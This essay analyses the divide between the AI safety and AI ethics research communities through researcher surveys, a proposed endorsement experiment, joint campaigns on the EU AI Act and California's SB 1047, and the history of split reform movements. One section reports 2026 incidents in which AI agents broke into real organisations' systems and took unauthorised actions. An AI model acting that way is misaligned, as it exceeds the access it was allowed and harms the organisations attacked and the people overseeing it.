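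Respondents' answers fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain much of the scepticism, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of –0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

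The survey also included an experiment, which gives some evidence about cause. Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three warnings about technology and one ordinary magazine article about AI, and then repeated the statements. Opinions hardly changed, whichever reading people had. This counts against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each reading, and none of them read for more than a few minutes.

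For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, inviting 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI since 2020 and analysing 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. They asked a more open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent). Bias accounted for 4.5 percent and existential risk for 3.4 percent.

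O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative dangers. But safety researchers also work on alignment and control, which another 4 percent named, and on malicious use, which topped the list. Researchers may also take seriously risks they didn't name. In the third of AI Impacts' surveys, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half the researchers put the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly permanent at 5 percent or more, and a researcher could give that answer and still worry most about misinformation. Each result also suits the people who ran the survey. AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk, and one of O'Donovan's co-authors is Jack Stilgoe, who has complained about the attention AI safety gets.

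Researchers' expectations of AI were correlated with their fears. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Five percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. The disagreement account predicts this, because people who expect powerful AI fear its power and people who don't expect it fear exaggeration. But those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which is the opposite of what most safety researchers want, so expecting powerful AI is not enough to put someone in AI safety.

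Some worries also varied with background. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men. An identity theorist could say that women feel they belong to a group that biased systems harm, while a defender of the disagreement account could say that women have seen more of the evidence. O'Donovan and colleagues recorded people's gender and whether they worked in a university, a company or the public sector, but not whether they belonged to AI safety or AI ethics, so their figures can't link these worries to either community.

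The newest survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), found that 33 percent of people who build AI and 10 percent of the public had a positive view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found 56 and 17 percent. The difference may partly reflect a change in attitudes and partly a change in who answered. Neither survey separates practitioners in the safety community from those in the ethics community.

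### Experts who share a conference

The 93 experts in the August 2026 study *Studying People to Study AI* weren't asked whether they belonged to AI safety or AI ethics, but the study's research areas come close to that division. The description of the "technical" area mentioned AI safety and alignment, and that of the "sociotechnical" area mentioned empirical work on ethics and fairness. Experts rated the risk from four scenarios: programmers lose their skills, minor languages disappear, biased systems make decisions about people, and misaligned AI drives humanity extinct. They rated the last two riskiest. Risk ratings did not differ significantly between the areas, even for extinction.

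If disagreement about the danger separates the two communities, technical and sociotechnical experts should have rated the risk of extinction differently. The lack of a clear difference isn't decisive, because the sample may lean towards people who get on with the other side and is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The question also defined risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely but immeasurably bad could give the same rating as someone who thinks it fairly likely.

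The experts did disagree about how to study the dangers. For each scenario, they rated methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, and methods that don't, such as an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people about 0.74 points higher on a five-point scale. Technical researchers preferred those methods too, but by 0.32 points less. They were less sure how to carry out such studies and worked with other disciplines less often.

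The study also included interviews with 17 experts, several of whom described pressure from their own group. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another, in a theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because colleagues would think she was there only to do "woman" research. A third had mentors who opposed working with human subjects at all. In each case the group influenced what the researcher did, but in the first it clearly did not change the student's mind.

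Counts of papers are therefore weaker evidence of what researchers believe than they seem. If young researchers publish what their supervisors will accept, a community can look more united in its journals than it is in private. The interviewees were probably more interested in human research than most, so their supervisors may have been resisting something few other students propose. Still, 77 of the 93 people surveyed identified with more than one research area, which suggests that many researchers have interests outside their main field.

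### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

Most surveys question people only once, so they can't show how opinions respond to new evidence. The evidence changed in 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. Safety researchers had long warned that capable systems would take unauthorised actions like these, and critics had called such dangers speculative.

People who stated their views before the break-ins make the best subjects for a test. Besides those already quoted, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement "openly regulatory interference", as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts, and other critics accused its signatories of trying to shut out competitors. The break-ins don't bear equally on all such claims:

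| Who | Earlier claim | How far the break-ins bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Margaret Mitchell, 2023 | Ignoring active harms is a privilege | A good deal, since break-ins by AI agents are now an active harm |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2023 | Existential risk is "just science fiction" | Somewhat, since agents that attack organisations are real, though extinction is a much larger step |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI that replaces humanity is a more serious threat than bias | Somewhat, if the break-ins make a takeover more likely |
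| Emily Bender, May 2026 | AI companies' warnings distract from environmental damage and exploited workers | Little, since an accurate warning can still distract |
| Joanna Bryson, 2023 | The extinction statement was an attempt to interfere with regulation | Not at all, since the claim is about the signatories' motives |
| Max Tegmark | Other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct | Not at all, since the claim is about priorities |

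Almost no incident could disprove half of these claims, because they are about motives or priorities. The events of 2026 are therefore a weaker test than they first appear. The test also requires comparing what the same people said before and after the break-ins. Without that comparison, the episode favours neither account.

The two accounts predict different statements from researchers. If beliefs decide which side researchers take, people who objected that the danger was speculative should now treat attacks by AI agents as a present harm, whatever they think of extinction. Safety researchers should be just as willing to accept evidence against their own views. For example, if the agents proved easy to stop, safety researchers should become slightly less confident that people couldn't switch off a dangerous system.

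If group membership decides which side researchers take, their reactions should depend on who reported the attack. An ethics researcher would call it marketing if a company's safety team reported it, and a scandal if a journalist who had investigated the company did. A safety researcher would treat the break-ins as proof of the whole argument for existential risk, but would lose interest in a comparable failure found by an ethics institute. People in the same community should also explain the attack in much the same way, even if they had earlier disagreed about what AI can do.

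An ethics researcher may say that the break-ins show a careless company rather than a dangerous machine. This could be an excuse made out of group loyalty, but it is also consistent with a belief many ethics researchers have always held, that harm begins with a system's owner.

People can also go on disagreeing after seeing the same evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the worried group initially put the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Suppose both groups thought such break-ins three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. After seeing one, the worried group should move to about 43 percent and the sceptics to 0.36 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them would have more than doubled. So researchers should look at whether people moved, and in which direction, rather than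 at whether they now agree.

It would be useful to survey those forecasters again, because their earlier numerical estimates are on record. O'Donovan and colleagues could also ask researchers again which one thing worries them most. If many more now named alignment and control, and the increase was as large among researchers in neither community, evidence would explain the change better than group loyalty.

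### Cohen's experiment

Experimenters can also change who supports a policy while keeping the policy the same. *Party Over Policy*, a 2003 paper by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, reported four studies in which American students read a news report about a welfare policy. Cohen varied how generous the policy was and which political party supported it. The students' opinions of the policy depended almost entirely on their own party's position, which outweighed both the policy's content and their own ideology, even when they were thinking carefully.

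The fourth study looked at how this happened. A party's support changed what students assumed the policy would do and what moral values they thought it expressed. They came to see it as a different policy, rather than knowingly backing one they disliked out of loyalty. Most denied that their party had influenced them, but they thought it had influenced other people, especially their opponents.

This resembles the AI dispute, in which each side attributes the other's views to its social circle and its own views to the evidence. It also suggests that belief and membership are hard to separate even in a single judgement. A researcher who hears that a proposed rule comes from AI safety researchers may assume that it concerns superintelligence and won't restrict today's products. If she then opposes it, she sincerely disagrees with the rule as she understands it, but her group membership has influenced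 that understanding.

People can favour their side's messages even when those messages are unrelated to what divides the sides. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 study by Paul Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans read aphorisms unrelated to party politics. Both groups agreed more with an aphorism when they thought a politician from their own party had said it.

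Later work makes Cohen's result look like an extreme case. His studies had between 28 and 79 students each. In a 2009 study, the political scientist Adam Berinsky asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Describing both parties as supporting intervention rather than opposing it raised approval by 12 to 22 percent. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties had a smaller effect, moving approval by 5 to 12 percent. *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* notes that estimates vary widely between studies, and that a large effect would mean little if it faded ten minutes after the survey.

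Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) found in two large experiments that information about a policy weakened the influence of parties, but encouraging people to think harder did not. Researchers know far more about AI than Cohen's students knew about welfare, so labels might influence them less, though perhaps only on their own subject. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on O'Donovan's survey from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that AI researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science. Many of them would know little more than an ordinary voter when judging a proposal about discrimination.

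### A version for AI researchers

The proposed experiment would show researchers from both communities the same AI proposal. A third would be told that AI safety researchers support it, a third that AI ethics researchers support it, and a third nothing about who supports it. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) describes this kind of design, called an endorsement experiment. Because the proposal stays the same, any difference in approval must come from the supporters named. This reveals how people feel about a group without asking them directly, which is useful when they might not admit to disliking it.

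Half of the participants in each third should read a strong version of the proposal and the other half a weak one. Without both versions, the experimenter could see whether a label changed people's minds but not whether it mattered more than the content. Some weeks earlier, participants would also need to say in a separate survey which community they belong to and how likely they think a catastrophe is. Asking on the same day would remind them of their side just before the test.

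Neither label would deceive anyone if the proposal were one that both communities have supported. Watermarks for synthetic media would work, since the 2023 pause letter asked for them and Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors agreed. The weak version might ask companies to adopt watermarks voluntarily, and the strong version might require them by law.

If beliefs decide which side researchers take, the strong and weak versions should receive different ratings and the labels should make little difference. If group membership decides, safety researchers should approve more when the label is "AI safety", and ethics researchers when it is "AI ethics", even among people who gave the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe beforehand. If both communities prefer the same label, that would suggest that one community has the better reputation.

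A small effect of the label would be ambiguous, because a safety researcher might reasonably mark down an ethics proposal if she has found earlier ones too vague to enforce. The experimenter could test this by giving some participants the full legal text. If the label stopped mattering once they could check the details, they had been using it as a clue to the content. If it still mattered, group loyalty would be the likelier explanation.

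Recruitment would be the main obstacle. To have a good chance of detecting a modest effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the experimenter would need about 175 people for each label in each community, or about 1,050 in total. Only about 5 percent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited finished their survey. At that rate the experiment would need nearly 20,000 invitations, which may be more than the number of active researchers in the two communities. Having each participant rate several proposals with different labels would reduce the number of people needed.

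Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with these two communities, though someone may have tried a version informally on a forum. The closest study is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether people prefer AI regulation developed by governments or by private firms. It also varies whether the rules prioritize innovation or people's safety, and whether they are national or international. However, it studies the public's preferences, and governments and firms are not rival communities of researchers.

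Cohen's last question would be easy to add. After rating the proposals, participants would say how much the names had influenced them and how much they thought the names had influenced researchers on the other side.

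## What joint policy campaigns show

Nobody has run that experiment on the two communities, but lawmakers create a rough substitute whenever they propose a rule for AI developers. People in both communities have to decide whether to support the rule and whom to work with. Many sign public letters, so anyone can look up who led a campaign, who joined it and who stayed away.

Each explanation makes a different prediction about who signs joint letters. If honest disagreement divides the communities, researchers should sign any letter whose effects they want, whoever wrote it, and decline when their beliefs lead to opposite choices, as with publishing model weights. If group identity divides them, the sponsor should matter more than the text, so an ethics researcher would refuse a letter from the Future of Life Institute that she would have signed if AI Now had sent it.

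Competition theorists would expect the two communities to campaign together for a law that binds every developer, because it serves both. They would expect conflict over measures with a limited number of places, such as seats on a board. Boundary work theory predicts disputes over which experts and harms the text names. It also suggests that organisations will be warier of signing than individuals, because an organisation lends its authority to whatever it signs.

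The lists are harder to interpret when both communities face the same opponent. If industry lobbyists threaten what both want, nearly every explanation allows for an alliance. Even the identity account does, since a goal that neither group can reach alone (a superordinate goal) may lead people to think of themselves as one larger group. Refusals to ally are therefore more informative than alliances.

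### How people cooperate without agreeing

Political scientists have studied alliances like these since the 1980s. In *Theories of the Policy Process* (2007), Paul Sabatier and Christopher Weible write that the specialists who try to influence one area of policy, such as California's water, usually form two to five "advocacy coalitions", which can include officials, campaigners, researchers and journalists. Members share certain beliefs and coordinate what they do, often for a decade or more.

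Sabatier and Weible sort beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are very general, such as how to weigh liberty against equality, and people mostly acquire them in childhood. Policy core beliefs apply these values to a whole policy area. They cover whose welfare counts, how serious the problem is, what causes it and how far governments should override markets. Coalitions form around these beliefs. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of a single programme, and change most easily.

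AI safety and AI ethics share only some policy core beliefs. Both want governments to restrain developers, but they disagree about which problem is most serious and what causes it. Sabatier and Weible describe a similar case in California, where commercial and recreational fishers both opposed marine protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem, so they worked as separate clusters within one coalition. The two AI communities could also form a coalition with separate clusters.

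People in a policy conflict also tend to see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they really are, which Sabatier and Weible call the "devil shift". They attribute it partly to people remembering defeats better than victories. Fear of a strong enemy makes people hold on to their allies. The devil shift should therefore bring the two AI communities together if both see the companies as the enemy, and keep them apart if they see each other that way. Yudkowsky's guess that people working on bias wanted to stop efforts to prevent extinction looks like an example of the devil shift between the two communities.

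The theory fits established policy areas best. Ingold, Fischer and Varone (2025) point out that people's beliefs about policy have probably not settled in new areas, so it is largely unclear how people organise there. AI policy is new enough that an alliance formed in 2023 might not predict much about 2026.

A second idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people in legal disputes can agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. Two judges might both rule that a landlord must repair a roof, though one cares about keeping contracts and the other about protecting the poor.

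In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers concerned with AI's near-term effects and those concerned with its long-term effects make agreements of this kind. They recommended this when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is technology that lets the authorities monitor and steer what people think. Some researchers oppose it because of surveillance today and others because a future generation might use it to impose its values permanently, but both groups can support the same restriction.

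Stix and Maas also give three reasons for caution. Nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends, so it may be brittle and can break down suddenly over a new question. Because it is a stopgap, reaching it early may cut short a conversation that would have led the two sides to a better policy. It can also be too vague to matter. Everyone can agree that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", but this doesn't specify what a developer should do.

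The third idea is the boundary object, which, despite its name, has nearly the opposite effect of boundary work. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 for things that several communities use together while understanding them differently. A hiker and a geologist, for example, may rely on the same map for different purposes. Wang argues in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) that the term "AI safety" works this way. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights counted discrimination among the things that make a system unsafe, while a 2024 Californian bill reserved the word for mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could be safe by one definition and unsafe by the other. People fight over this vagueness when they do boundary work, but it also lets them cooperate, at least until someone has to define the term.

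### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. A program for screening job applicants counted as high-risk and had to meet requirements such as documentation. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, had no fixed use, so their developers were exempt unless they substantially adapted a model for a high-risk purpose. The EU's member governments later proposed some duties for these developers, but exempted those who excluded high-risk uses in the model's instructions, unless they had reason to expect misuse.

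In April 2023, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues criticized both versions in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act*. They argued that hate speech and leaked personal data come from how a developer trains a model, so a small company that builds a product on the model can't remove them and usually can't even inspect the training data. They called the opt-out a loophole that would let rich companies pass responsibility to firms with fewer resources. They also warned against narrow tests that would turn evaluation into box-ticking.

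A safety researcher could accept the brief's main argument unchanged, even though it doesn't mention extinction. If a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, the company that puts it into a customer-service chatbot can't fix that either. The Future of Life Institute (2023) took the same position that summer in a paper for the negotiators. It praised the European Parliament for placing most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose systems, because they had the money and knowledge to comply. It then asked for changes that reflected its own worries, so that the law would also cover systems that can act (by creating dangerous chemicals, for example) or plan far ahead.

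People from both communities signed the brief, which lists 63 individuals and nine organisations. According to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, researchers from AI Now, Gebru's institute and the Mozilla Foundation helped lead the work. Judging by their employers, about 16 of the 63 signatories came from the safety side or from organisations concerned mainly with advanced AI. Six worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and four at The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. Another six came from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which doesn't clearly belong to either side.

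People on both sides of the divide signed Gebru's brief in April, within weeks of the quarrel over the pause letter. At the end of March, Gebru had signed the reply describing longtermism as a dangerous ideology. Dan Hendrycks, who signed the brief, runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in May. Meredith Whittaker also signed it, and in June she dismissed existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", according to Häggström. Häggström signed the brief too, a year before he accused Gebru and Torres in an essay of deceptively escalating the conflict.

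This counts against a strong version of the identity account, at least for the safety researchers who signed, because they knew who was leading the campaign. But these signatories may have been friendlier to AI ethics than their colleagues were. Three of them, Cave, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Whittlestone, had already tried to connect near-term and long-term concerns.

The nine organisations that signed were research institutes, campaign groups and similar bodies outside AI safety, such as Data & Society and AlgorithmWatch. Some staff of safety organisations signed by name, but their employers did not. None of the brief's eight named contacts came from the safety community either. The boundary-work account predicts such caution from organisations, but there are more mundane explanations. An institute may need its board's approval, while a researcher can decide in an afternoon, and nobody may have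 asked the safety organisations to sign.

The two communities also shared an opponent, the software industry lobby group BSA, which argued that including general-purpose AI would "directly counter the main objective" of an act built around well-defined high-risk uses. The side that wanted general-purpose AI included largely won. The final act, which became law in 2024, places specific duties on developers of general-purpose models, and heavier ones if their models pose "systemic risk".

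### What happened when someone had to list the risks

"Systemic risk" was a good boundary object. The act describes it in terms of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so both communities could find their concerns in it. The act left it to a code of practice to specify which risks developers should assess. In Avaaz's *Human rights in the AI Act*, rights groups had already asked the act's negotiators to resist any suggestion that voluntary codes were enough for general-purpose models.

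The third draft of the code, in March 2025, treated the two communities' concerns differently. Loss of control was among the risks developers had to assess. Risks to fundamental rights, and the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images, appeared only in an appendix of risks developers could choose to consider. The drafters reasoned that a systemic risk had to come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and that companies further down the supply chain could deal with harms to rights.

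Sixteen organisations and individual experts objected in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), from the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group. They repeated the 2023 brief's argument that bias and abuse begin partly in how a developer trains a model, and said that a company allowed to choose its own risks would also be choosing what outside assessors could examine. In support, they quoted the main international report on AI safety, which lists biased outputs and abusive images among already well-established harms.

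The signatories asked the drafters to list the other risks alongside loss of control, not to replace it. The list could include both, so the two concerns weren't competing for one place. The signatories feared that the drafters were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign it. According to the letter, the drafters had said the change would make compliance easy because it adopted a framework that many companies already used, and nearly all of the companies' frameworks neglected human rights. If that is right, ethics concerns lost their place because the companies had already accepted the safety list, whether or not any safety researcher wanted the others left out.

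The agreement on general-purpose models lasted, but the people campaigning for it changed. The Future Society is the only name on both lists, represented by four staff members in 2023 and as an organisation in 2025. The Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI are missing from the second list, but so are AI Now, Mozilla and Gebru's institute, so their absence is little evidence about either community. The reason may only be that European groups organised the letter. The episode supports Stix and Maas's warning about brittleness. The two sides had agreed that developers should answer for their models but not which harms this covered, so the drafters of the code had to decide.

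### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, was a safety measure from the start. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, wanted developers of the largest models to guard against disasters such as mass-casualty events. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers.

Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* names three co-sponsors of the bill, and only the Center for AI Safety belongs to the safety community. The others are the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Co-sponsors help draft a bill and lobby for it, which takes far more work than signing a letter. Sabatier and Weible call this kind of joint work strong coordination. In weak coordination, allies only watch and support each other.

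*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists some of the bill's supporters and opponents. The supporters include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Elon Musk, and Hollywood actors and their unions. The paper also lists OpenAI as a supporter, apparently by mistake. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that no major AI company supported the bill, and OpenAI wrote to Wiener that month to oppose it. Anthropic became more favourable to the bill only after Wiener had amended it.

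None of the nine organisations that signed the EU brief appears in the sample on either side. Some may have taken a position without being sampled, but the bill gave them less to support. Wang points out that it defined safety in terms of mass casualties and financial damage, so a developer could comply with it and still sell a model that discriminated against job applicants. An ethics institute could have decided that its time was better spent elsewhere without disliking the Center for AI Safety.

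Most of the recorded objections are about the bill's content. Meta and Google told lawmakers that it would drive innovation out of California (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill*, 2024), and more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it. Other critics feared that the bill would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights. Wiener tried to address this by limiting some duties to models that the developer still controlled and by exempting people who spent less than $10 million on adapting a model (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill, saying it would stifle innovation.

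One objection to the bill resembles the ethicists' complaint about AI safety. Academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, joined by junior researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, said the bill would do damage "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". CalChamber (2024), the state's business lobby, reprinted the statement approvingly. But the signatories were AI researchers in general, and they worried about California's competitiveness, which ethicists seldom mention. An ethics researcher might share their reasons for doubting the danger, but probably wouldn't want developers to have as much freedom as they did.

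Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size, regardless of whether they were used for important decisions or in risky settings. His reasoning resembled the EU's first draft, which regulated uses and which Gebru and her co-signatories had opposed. A governor under pressure from the technology industry could thus use a respectable argument about present harms to reject a bill that would have restrained the companies.

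The alliance continued after the veto. Encode and the Economic Security Project's Californian arm returned in 2025 to co-sponsor a successor bill, SB 53, which relied more on requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. Newsom signed it that September. The Center for AI Safety was not a sponsor this time, but another safety group, the Secure AI Project, was.

### Two campaigns in 2025

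In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban said differing state laws would slow companies down. AI Now and the Future of Life Institute opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

An alliance against a ban is easier to form than one behind a bill, because the allies don't have to agree on a text. The same vote protected Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems, which an ethics researcher might want to defend, and the chance of a successor to SB 1047, which a safety researcher might hope for. This alliance is also weak evidence about the divide, because few explanations predict that either community would have supported the ban. It does show that mutual dislike wasn't strong enough to keep either organisation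 out of a campaign that the other had joined.

At the other extreme, anyone who signs the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence accepts that superintelligence is possible, or at least worth forbidding. Many ethics researchers think such talk helps companies sell their products. They could refuse to sign because of what the call says or because of who published it, and the list of signatures wouldn't show which. The number of signatures doesn't help either, since members of the public could sign and nobody recorded which community they came from.

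| Campaign | From AI safety | From AI ethics and related causes | Opponents and their reasons | Did the alliance last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU brief on general-purpose models, 2023 | About 16 individuals, no organisations | Led it, with nine organisations | Software industry: the act should regulate uses | The shared aim did, with mostly new names |
| EU code of practice letter, 2025 | The Future Society, the closest to this side | Rights and children's groups, the Ada Lovelace Institute | The code's drafters: rights risks arise further down the chain | It connects to the 2023 brief through one organisation |
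| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Center for AI Safety, Hinton, Bengio | Encode Justice, Economic Security Project Action, actors' unions | Meta, Google, startups, some academics: innovation and open models | Yes, two of three co-sponsors returned in 2025 |
| Against a federal ban on state laws, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | AI Now | Supporters of the ban: state laws form a patchwork | The campaign ended with the Senate vote |

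### Whether refusals follow the content or the sponsor

On balance, these cases suggest that a proposal's content mattered more than who backed it. Safety researchers signed a text that their best-known critic had led, because it asked for something they wanted. The Stochastic Parrots authors rejected the pause letter but accepted some of its recommendations, so they were at least judging it point by point. Opponents of SB 1047 mostly objected to the bill itself, and several of their objections would have applied whoever had sponsored it.

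The same people also had different allies on different questions. Häggström notes that all three possible alliances between ethics, safety and accelerationism have had supporters. In the June 2023 debate on existential risk, Melanie Mitchell argued alongside Yann LeCun of Meta, whom Häggström counts as an accelerationist, against Bengio and Tegmark. A year later LeCun opposed SB 1047. An ethicist who doubts extinction and distrusts companies will agree with LeCun about extinction and with the safety researchers about companies. The disagreement account predicts this for people with mixed views.

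It is hard to tell whether a campaign's sponsor or its content explains who signs, because the two usually go together. Safety organisations mostly sponsor measures against catastrophe, and ethics institutes mostly sponsor measures against present harms. The cases include safety researchers signing an ethics-led text, but no well-known critic of AI safety signing a safety-led one. Content could explain this too, since safety researchers generally accept that bias is real, while many ethicists doubt that extinction is likely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's papers are lopsided in the same way. Separating the effects of sponsor and content would require a measure on jobs or discrimination sponsored by a safety organisation. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration comes close, since it covers jobs and the concentration of power. If ethicists who had made the same demands elsewhere declined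 to sign it without objecting to the text, the sponsor would be the more likely reason.

Some ethicists reject an alliance on principle. In Häggström's summary, Émile Torres argues that AI safety and accelerationism grew from the same movements, so even safety researchers who now want a slowdown would join the race to superintelligence once they thought the alignment problem was solved. Torres regards superintelligence as a Western, colonial project that can't turn out well. Part of this is guilt by association, which the identity account would predict. But Torres also makes a claim about what safety researchers ultimately want, and many of them do hope for a well-aligned superintelligence some day.

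Stix and Maas would answer that two groups can support a bill today without agreeing about superintelligence, and can stop working together when their aims diverge. Their answer overlooks the respectability that a rights group lends a safety organisation by campaigning beside it, which lasts longer than the bill. Someone who thinks the safety community's aims are dangerous may reasonably refuse to lend it that respectability, even for a bill she likes. Her refusal depends on who the sponsor is, but it rests on a belief about the sponsor's goals that might be right.

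Signing an open letter also takes little commitment and carries almost no risk for an academic, so the lists of signatories probably exaggerate how willing the two communities are to work together. Some signatories took more risk. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported SB 1047, which several of those companies were lobbying against. Signatories still employed at the companies opposing the bill were publicly contradicting their employers, so their signatures are better evidence of belief than those on most open letters.

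Companies and campaign groups also choose their positions differently. Sabatier and Weible cite a study of offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more to organisations with an economic stake than to those with an ideological one. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is therefore weak evidence of what its researchers believe, and AI Now's signature is better evidence of its staff's opinions than a company's would be. But a campaign group also has to consider its funders and reputation, and its leaders may sign despite objections from some staff.

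## Splits and mergers in earlier reform movements

The campaigns that AI safety and AI ethics groups have shared since 2023 are too recent to show whether such alliances last, but older reform movements have longer histories. American suffragists split in 1869 and reunited in 1890, and American trade unions split in the 1930s and merged in 1955. In 1990 environmental justice groups, which fight pollution in poor and mostly non-white neighbourhoods, accused the large conservation organisations of racism. The two sides have since cooperated unevenly and never merged.

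### What makes a case comparable

In all three cases, two groups wanted changes from the same powerful people, disagreed about what mattered most, and sought support from the same public. The same is true of AI safety and AI ethics. But unlike AI safety and AI ethics, the rival suffragists had once belonged to the same organisation, as had the rival unions. The environmental case is closer, because the community groups had never belonged to the organisations they criticised.

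Many people in AI safety and AI ethics are researchers as well as activists, which also limits the comparison. Union leaders can settle a dispute by dividing up factories, but researchers can't settle a disagreement about the likelihood of extinction by bargaining. Neither community has a membership list or a president who could sign a merger. Earlier movements are therefore a better guide to how the two might share campaigns and public standing than to whether they will agree about the danger.

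Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019), in *Infighting and Insurrection*, distinguish "infighting", in which activists argue but keep their ties to each other, from "schism", in which a dispute ends with some of them leaving. They criticise William Gamson's influential 1975 study of 53 American protest groups, in which he concluded that factional splits were associated with failure. Gamson counted only formal schisms, so he couldn't show what happened to groups that argued and stayed together.

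### Women's suffrage, 1869 to 1890

After the Civil War, campaigners for women's suffrage and Black suffrage worked together in the American Equal Rights Association. The Fifteenth Amendment divided them because it barred states from denying the vote because of race but not because of sex. Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed the amendment, and Lucy Stone supported it. Black women stood to gain nothing from it directly. Sojourner Truth, who was born into slavery, had already complained of hearing "not a word about the colored woman", as quoted in the National Park Service's *Why the Women's Rights Movement Split Over the 15th Amendment*.

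The association broke up in 1869. Stanton and Anthony founded the National Woman Suffrage Association, whose leaders were all women. It sought a federal amendment and took up other causes, such as divorce reform. Stone and Julia Ward Howe founded the American Woman Suffrage Association, which included men and campaigned mainly state by state. The leaders of the two groups were socially much alike, since most were white northerners who had worked against slavery.

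The suffragists Stanton and Anthony competed with Stone for money and readers. They had started their newspaper, *The Revolution*, with help from George Francis Train, a wealthy Democrat whose racism appalled Stone. In 1870 Stone launched a rival paper, the *Woman's Journal*. A few months later Anthony gave up *The Revolution*, which had left her $10,000 in debt.

The states ratified the Fifteenth Amendment that same year, which ended the original dispute almost at once, but the two associations stayed apart for another twenty years. Their strategies differed less than their reputations suggest. In 1871, the American association's leaders petitioned Congress for women's right to vote in Washington, D.C., and the territories, according to the archive site DocsTeach. Rivalry between the organisations and old grievances explain the continued separation better than the amendment does. This favours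 the competition and identity accounts, though the two sides still disagreed about how many other causes to take on.

Early attempts at reconciliation failed, according to Crusade for the Vote's *Suffragists Unite*. Stone's daughter, Alice Stone Blackwell, led the talks that succeeded in 1890. Ten years earlier, Stanton's daughter, Harriot Stanton Blatch, had insisted that her mother and Anthony cover the rival association in their *History of Woman Suffrage*, and they asked her to write the chapter. Both daughters were children when the movement split.

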